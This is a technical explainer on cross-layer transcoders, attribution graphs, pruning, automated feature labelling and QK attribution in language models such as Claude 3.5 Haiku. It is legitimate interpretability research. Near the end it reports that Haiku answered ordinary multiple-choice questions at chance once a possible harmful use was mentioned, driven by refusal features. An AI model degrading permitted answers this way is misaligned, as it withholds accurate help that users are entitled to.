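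$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder matrix from features at layer $\ell'$ to the output at layer $\ell$. For the third layer, the sum is

$$\hat{y}^3 = W_{\text{dec}}^{1 \to 3} a^1 + W_{\text{dec}}^{2 \to 3} a^2 + W_{\text{dec}}^{3 \to 3} a^3$$

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) would have only the last term. Since a cross-layer transcoder feature has a different decoder vector for each layer it writes to, one Copenhagen feature near the start of the model can replace the whole chain.

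Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together by minimising the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the CLT's outputs and the real MLP outputs $y^\ell$:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$$

The sparsity penalty is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left( c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell \right)$$

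where $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly it levels off.

Tanh rises from 0 and flattens near 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore approximates a count of the active features. The penalty in the 2024 transcoders keeps rising with the activation, which encourages activations that are too small. The formula includes the decoder's length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

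### Size and accuracy

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. For the largest CLT on each model, they reported:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
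| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The normalised error is roughly the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce. For Haiku, more than a fifth was missing even with 30 million features.

Larger CLTs had lower errors, and their features scored better on automated tests of interpretability. But their features were also narrower, which can split a concept of interest across many features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew.

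### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues swap the original model's MLP layers for the trained CLT and call the result the replacement model. Its attention layers work as usual. Running it is a harder test than measuring reconstruction error, because during training the CLT always read the residual stream of the original model. In the replacement model, the features at layer 10, for example, read a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers, and these errors can compound.

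With the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The researchers drew these prompts at random from an open dataset and kept only those where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed easy tokens, which would have raised the score, and every prompt the original got wrong, so the 50% doesn't measure how often the two models agree on ordinary text. CLTs did better than PLTs on this test, and both did better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

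A replacement model that gives different answers from the original on half of these prompts can't explain all of the original's answers. So to study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the error-corrected version, which they call the local replacement model.

### What the extra decoders buy

In one comparison, the average path from the prompt's tokens to the output had a length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break them and stop researchers from tracing further back.

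CLT graphs also leave less unexplained than PLT graphs. Researchers measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back through features to the prompt's tokens. The rest comes from reconstruction errors, whose causes the graph doesn't show. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs, each with 10 million features.

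Researchers from five organisations later repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that CLTs generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but that PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

The CLT's shorter paths may sometimes be wrong. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT has reproduced the model's outputs by a different mechanism.

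### Training costs

For a model with $L$ layers, a set of PLTs needs $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$. With 16 layers, that is 16 matrices for the PLTs and 136 for the CLT. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) calculate that a CLT with about 98,000 features per layer would have about 27.4 billion parameters on Llama 3.2 1B, which itself has roughly one billion.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours.

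A CLT's many decoders are less of a disadvantage than they might seem, because a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others. They still suggest PLTs for groups that find them easier to implement. Training a CLT involves training all layers at once and moving more data between chips, whereas researchers can train PLTs one layer at a time.

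Storage is another obstacle. According to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, saving the activations of every layer of Llama 3.2 1B for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. Researchers usually save them to shuffle the tokens before training. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, but the five-organisation collaboration saw little effect on the finished transcoders. Smaller groups may therefore be able to skip shuffling.

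The collaboration also looked for cheaper ways to get the benefits of a CLT. One candidate was the skip transcoder, which adds a learned linear map from the MLP layer's input straight to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x$$

Skip PLTs had lower reconstruction errors than ordinary PLTs, but their replacement scores were generally no better. The researchers suspect that the linear map passes on errors from earlier layers. A version of the CLT that shares decoder weights between features did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection added, it came close to a CLT of the same size.

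Training transcoders directly to reproduce GPT-2's predictions reduced the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Better predictions from the replacement model therefore don't guarantee that its graphs explain more.

### Open transcoders and libraries

Anthropic hasn't released its code for training CLTs, so other groups have built their own. By August 2025, researchers could download CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and transcoders for Qwen3 4B, a model trained to write out its reasoning (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). By then, EleutherAI, a research group, had also released a CLT training library for people with few GPUs.

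Researchers have mostly used per-layer transcoders for larger models. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), researchers used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs to train one for each MLP layer they targeted in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token and set the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of tuning a penalty.

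The broadest open release is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's Gemma 3 models. It provides per-layer transcoders, with and without skip connections, for every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. To save computation, they initialised each CLT with features from already trained transcoders, leaving out later features that closely resembled ones picked from earlier layers. The whole release, including many SAEs, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025).

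CLT-Forge, a library Draye and colleagues released in 2026, handles the whole process from saving activations to labelling features and displaying graphs. It splits the features across GPUs and saves computation by multiplying only the decoder vectors of active features. It compresses the saved activations, which reduced the storage for one training run on 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to 4. In that run, the researchers trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training took about 17.5 hours on eight H100s, and the CLT explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Draye and colleagues list open CLTs for larger models as future work.

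*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers, about half of the active features closely matched single neurons in the original MLP layer, so some of the readable units that transcoders find already existed in the original model.

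## Computing and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect one another. The local replacement model is the version of the replacement model that has been error-corrected for one prompt.

### Building the local replacement model

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the construction for per-layer transcoders, and it works the same way for a cross-layer transcoder. In outline:

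1. **Record.** Run the original model on the prompt. Save the attention patterns, the output of every MLP layer, and the denominators that layer normalisation divides by.
2. **Reconstruct.** Give the transcoder the residual stream from this run. This yields the active features and a reconstruction $\hat{y}$ of each MLP output $y$.
3. **Find the errors.** At every layer and token position, compute $\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}$.
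4. **Substitute and freeze.** Replace each MLP output with $\hat{y} + \varepsilon$, and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

If an MLP layer outputs (2.0, 1.0) at some position and the transcoder reconstructs it as (1.7, 1.2), the error is (0.3, −0.2). Adding the error to the reconstruction restores the original output. The errors are constants computed for this prompt and would be wrong for any other.

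Because the match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the features explain anything. A transcoder with no active features would also match perfectly, since the errors would contain the whole of every MLP output. How much the features explain depends on how much of the computation runs through them rather than through the errors.

After freezing, the only remaining non-linear step is each feature's threshold. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

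### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one token in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Logit | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

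A feature active at two positions appears as two nodes. Hanna and Ameisen include logit nodes for the fewest tokens that together cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten.

Error nodes have no incoming edges because nobody knows what caused the error.

An edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. If the source is a feature with activation $a_s$, the edge is

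$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two nodes, which plays the same role as the virtual weights between layers in a small transformer. For cross-layer features it is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target reads at layer $\ell_t$, so the sum covers every layer where the source can write to the target's input.

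The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target, whether they stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads.

Suppose a source feature at layer 3 feeds a target feature at layer 6 at the same position, with no attention head involved. If the source's decoder vectors at layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05 with the target's encoder vector, the virtual weight is their sum, 0.35. If the source's activation is 2, the edge is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7.

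Working out every pair of nodes like this would be slow, so Ameisen and colleagues find all the edges into a target with a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training. They place the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream and send it backwards through the model. Stop-gradients block the pass at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators, so only the linear routes remain. The weight of each edge is the dot product of the vector that arrives at the source node with the vector the source wrote.

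For a logit node, the pass starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary, so an edge into "Austin" measures support for "Austin" relative to other tokens. A feature that raised every logit equally would have an edge weight of zero.

Unlike the scores from attribution patching, these edges are exact for the model they describe, because everything between one feature and the next is linear. Hanna and Ameisen report that computing edges into at most 7,500 features takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

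Linearity also means that the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Leaving out any constant bias,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues write $w$ in this formula where they mean $A$. The weights alone can't give the feature's input, because it also depends on how active each source is. If a "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.9 from "capital", 0.2 from an error node and −0.3 from a feature for another state, its input is 2.0. If its threshold is 0.5, its activation is also 2.0, and the graph shows where all of it came from.

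### Influence along longer paths

An edge represents only a direct effect, so "Dallas" may have a small edge to the "Austin" logit and still matter a great deal through "Texas". To measure this indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each edge represents a share of its target's input.

Here is a graph with two tokens, two features, one error node and one output:

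| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 → f1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Token 2 → f1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Token 2 → f2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| f1 → output | 3 | 0.60 |
| f2 → output | 1 | 0.20 |
| Error → output | 1 | 0.20 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all paths between them. Token 1 reaches the output only through f1, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Token 2 has two paths, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.60 + 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.35. The error node's influence is 0.20.

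In a real graph there are far too many paths to list. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of shares, then $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The matrix of total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can loop. When a graph has several logit nodes, researchers average a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

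Taking absolute values means that influence ignores the signs of the edges. If a feature receives 5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is only 1, but the two sources count for 56% and 44% of its input. Influence therefore indicates how much a node is involved in the computation, but a reader has to check the edge signs to learn whether the node helped or hindered the output.

### How much the graph explains

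The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. In the example, it is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. It is one of two scores that summarise how much of the influence comes from errors.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output. In the example, f1 and f2 get all their input from tokens and score 1, while the output scores 0.80. Giving the output itself a weight of 1, the average is

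$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 0.2 + 1} \approx 0.89$$

Completeness is the more lenient score because it gives partial credit. If every node on a five-step path gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.90, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the tokens.

This helps to explain the gap between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. On the "Examiner interviews" prompt, their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, but their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The per-layer graph explained nearly as much of each feature's immediate input, but its paths probably had more steps, with some of the explanation lost at each. Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph on the Copenhagen prompt. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives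 about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores, although this is only a rough check because the lengths come from a different prompt.

The replacement score was also more sensitive than completeness in later experiments. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a language model and then computed graphs with a CLT trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related facts. The error nodes had absorbed whatever the old CLT could no longer model, so a graph can still score fairly well on completeness while missing what a researcher wants to explain.

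*Cross-Layer TopK* compares ways of choosing which transcoder features stay active. Keeping the 360 most active features on each token across all layers, rather than a fixed number from each layer, raised the average replacement score by 0.04, from 0.577, and completeness by 0.008, from 0.894.

Sometimes error nodes make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see that refusal features were active but not what had activated them. Such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. The problem also occurs with more ordinary prompts. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important paths "in many cases".

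Neither score measures whether the features have the right labels, or whether the original model works in the same way.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most of them hardly affect the output, so researchers prune the graph before reading it.

Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then recompute influence on the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence. In the example above, the edge from token 2 to f1 has a share of 0.25 and f1's influence is 0.60, so the edge scores 0.15, the lowest in the graph. They keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

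These defaults typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and ending up with something a person can read. For one prompt, which like the example below asked the model to complete an acronym, they published graphs at four node thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
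|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness scores count everything that pruning removes as error. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12. Raising it another 0.17 takes 181 more nodes, each of which someone has to interpret. At the default setting, 30% of the input to the important nodes counts as error, some of it from real transcoder errors and some from features that pruning removed.

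Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a transcoder with fewer active features. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues tested combinations of this approach and pruning on GPT-2 and found that using both worked better than using either alone. They recommend training the transcoder to have five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest.

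Computing a full graph for a long prompt is wasteful because most of it is then discarded. Ameisen and colleagues can instead build the graph outwards from the output. At each step, they compute the edges into the most influential nodes found so far, treating unexamined nodes as error nodes. They stop when the graph reaches a chosen size.

### Reading a graph: the acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

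A person reading the graph starts at the "DAG" logit and works backwards through the largest incoming edges. These lead to a feature the researchers labelled "say DAG", which promotes "DAG". It gets input from features that promote a single letter in a particular place, such as "say D_" for a D at the start and "say _A" for an A after the first letter. Those features get their input from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The links from a word to its letter run through the OV circuits of attention heads, because the word features are at earlier positions and the letter features are at the last one.

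Two other groups of features support the answer. One is active inside acronyms generally, and the other is active on an N that begins an acronym. Both are consistent with the model's need to recognise the task and continue from the N already in the prompt. The word features also have direct edges to the logit, which bypass the features in between.

"National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, and a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show this.

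Turning a pruned graph into this account takes a lot of human judgement, starting with labelling the features. To label a feature, the researchers read passages where it was active and looked at the tokens it promoted most. Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to particular words, and so are features in late layers that promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers may also have to look at their neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human ones more reliable.

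Human labels can also be wrong. When the researchers later studied two-digit addition, they could check what a feature did on every possible problem, which isn't possible for most topics. They found that they had made numerous mistakes by reading text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for any sum that ends in 5.

Researchers next decide which features to combine into supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on a prompt. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and all three had positive edges to the same later features. The same grouping might make no sense on a prompt about digital cameras.

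The researchers grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects, or had similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They also included features with several unrelated meanings if one of those meanings was relevant. For example, in a graph about Michael Jordan, the group for the name contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. None of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

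The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the features in the target supernode. Each feature contributes the sum of its edges from the source supernode, and features that get more of their input from outside their own supernode count for more.

Finally, the researchers simplify their diagrams by omitting features they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. For this reason, they don't calculate completeness for these diagrams. The published scores describe the full or pruned graph, so they don't show how much of the computation the diagrams include.

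### Open tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in the company's fellowship programme. Decode Research built a version into Neuronpedia, its website for exploring the insides of models, where people can make graphs without writing code. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reported that more than 7,000 graphs were made there within a few months. EleutherAI independently released another library, called Attribute.

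With circuit-tracer, a user enters a prompt, computes and prunes the graph, and then labels and groups nodes in a browser. The user can also change feature activations and see the effect on the output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Transcoders are often much bigger than the model they explain, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

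In 2025 the library worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a fork of the library, now lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a form of circuit tracing that includes attention.

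These tools compute a graph in seconds or minutes, but fully annotating one by hand can take one to two hours. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual" and see this as an obstacle to combining many graphs into an account of a whole task.

### Automating labels and supernodes

A feature's behaviour on one prompt can be misleading. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "is", which could suggest that it responds to that word. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) checked the feature on several related sentences. It was active on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

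Their method, which they first released in November 2025, does this for every feature in a pruned graph. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and fixed rules then sort the features by how they respond. A feature may detect a single word, detect a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see why any feature is in its group.

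For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, including "Texas" and "say Austin". The resulting subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt on Neuronpedia scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it contained only 21 features, and including more features tends to raise both scores.

Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups did what their labels suggested. For prompts about cities in the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for the prompt's state and amplified those from the Dallas graph, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked, and the features with the most influence in the graph worked for at most six states. The labels therefore carry information that influence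 alone does not. However, even in the test of the human groups, the features to suppress came from the automatic method, because no human annotations existed for the other states.

Across all pairs of states, the best intervention Birardi and Paulo could find for each pair produced the intended capital 72.8% of the time. The figure was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. It isn't clear whether the failures came from the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder. All four tasks have the same two-step form as the Dallas prompt. The researchers hadn't tested how much their results depended on the exact thresholds in the rules.

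*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes by what they do in the graph. For each node, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the node's activation and how much the node contributed to each candidate output. It then clusters nodes whose profiles of contributions are similar across many prompts. One language model writes descriptions of each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's profile from the description alone. A description scores higher when the prediction is more accurate.

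The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups of nodes, here MLP neurons, that people had already identified in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the Dallas question. The language model did about as well as a human expert at describing what activated a group, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. It did better at describing a group's effect on the output, with 0.81 against 0.65. But the researchers used the same score to pick the best of the language model's 20 attempts for each group, which may account for some of its lead. They still chose the number of clusters by hand.

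An even simpler approach is to give a language model a list of feature descriptions and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this with GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The model first named groups for the 50 most influential features, then assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

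Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In another, it had to pick out passages that activated the group's features, and it did equally well on both kinds of group. Both tests measure whether a group has a coherent description. A person may have merged features for a reason that only makes sense in the graph, like the shared first letter of "Digital", and such groups could score badly even if they are right.

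On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position, all of which human readers use.

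Annotation that takes little effort lets researchers search for interesting graphs without choosing the behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model rate them, read the top ten themselves, and found two interesting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and many features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but the graph alone can't establish that, since "North Fork" is a common name for a river and could activate such features without any plan.

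## Explaining where attention looks

Researchers freeze the attention patterns when they compute an attribution graph, so the graph shows what a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues treat freezing the patterns as the first half of the job and explaining them as the second. On some prompts, nearly everything of interest is in the explanation of the patterns.

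### Two uninformative graphs

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, so the model copied the name from earlier in the text. The graph doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another, because it leaves out the QK circuit. An induction head would attend to "Sally" because it followed the first "Aunt", and that match happens in the QK circuit.

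The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The main edge in the graph runs from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" logit. The task is to choose 1945 over the other dates, but a model that always copied the second option could produce much the same graph.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

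Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover these cases. They started from the score that a head gives to an earlier position $k$ from position $q$. Before the softmax, and without a scaling constant, this score is $s(q,k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the query-side and key-side vectors and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK circuit.

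A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream can rewrite each of the two vectors as a sum of active features, plus a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is a feature's activation and $v_i$ is its direction. Putting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s(q,k) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \left( v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

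Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution and read it by listing the terms in order of size.

They tried it on a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", which ends in "Aunt Mary" and which Haiku completes with "Sue". At the final "Mary", two pairs of features independently raised the score of "Sue", and the cross terms between them contributed little. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

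| Feature at "Mary" (query) | With "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (activation 3) | With "name of aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (activation 1) | 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The total score is 4.2. Without the "token after 'Mary'" feature, it would be 1.2, and the weight on "Sue" relative to any other position would fall by a factor of about 20 because the softmax is exponential. The real list was longer. One entry paired the query-side bias with general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

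QK attribution explains a single score, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A head may attend to "Sue" partly because something lowered another word's score. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but must find the important ones by hand. Many models also rotate the queries and keys, which makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens. The simple formula omits this rotation.

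### Connecting scores to the graph

A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. An edge in a transcoder graph adds up all routes between two features, including chains of heads in successive layers. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so a route can pass through each layer in 13 ways, counting the one that skips attention. Over five layers that makes about 371,000 routes, before counting the different positions they can pass through.

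Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then involve several heads side by side but never a chain of them. It is the sum of a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP layer and a part that stays in the residual stream. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the attention part is

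$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s \right) A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

where $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the weight that head $h$ at $p_t$ gives to $p_s$. Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and then lists the QK attributions for those heads at the same two positions.

The method has two main drawbacks. First, it does not use transcoders, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may describe only this one prompt. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. Second, the number of feature pairs grows quadratically, so 100 active features at each position produce 10,000 pairs to examine per head.

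### Induction and multiple choice revisited

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions showed that the heads matched both names in general and the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side at "Sally", without changing what the heads would copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

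They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

An earlier set of heads moved the information about "Aunt" to "Sally", as a previous-token head would. But their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with features at "Aunt" that represent titles before a name, such as "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts.

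For the World War II question, the heads that selected "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of that option. Part of this response came from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers at all times. Another part came from features that indicate an upcoming multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, which shifted the model's answer. They could only partly trace how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

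Anthropic researchers later used the method on 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. Harm-detection features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side, reducing attention to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that this interaction caused most of the errors.

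### Opposites and false statements

Kamath and colleagues also explained a graph for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", in which features for "small" led to features for "large". The heads that carried these edges attended to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features on the query side. When they suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

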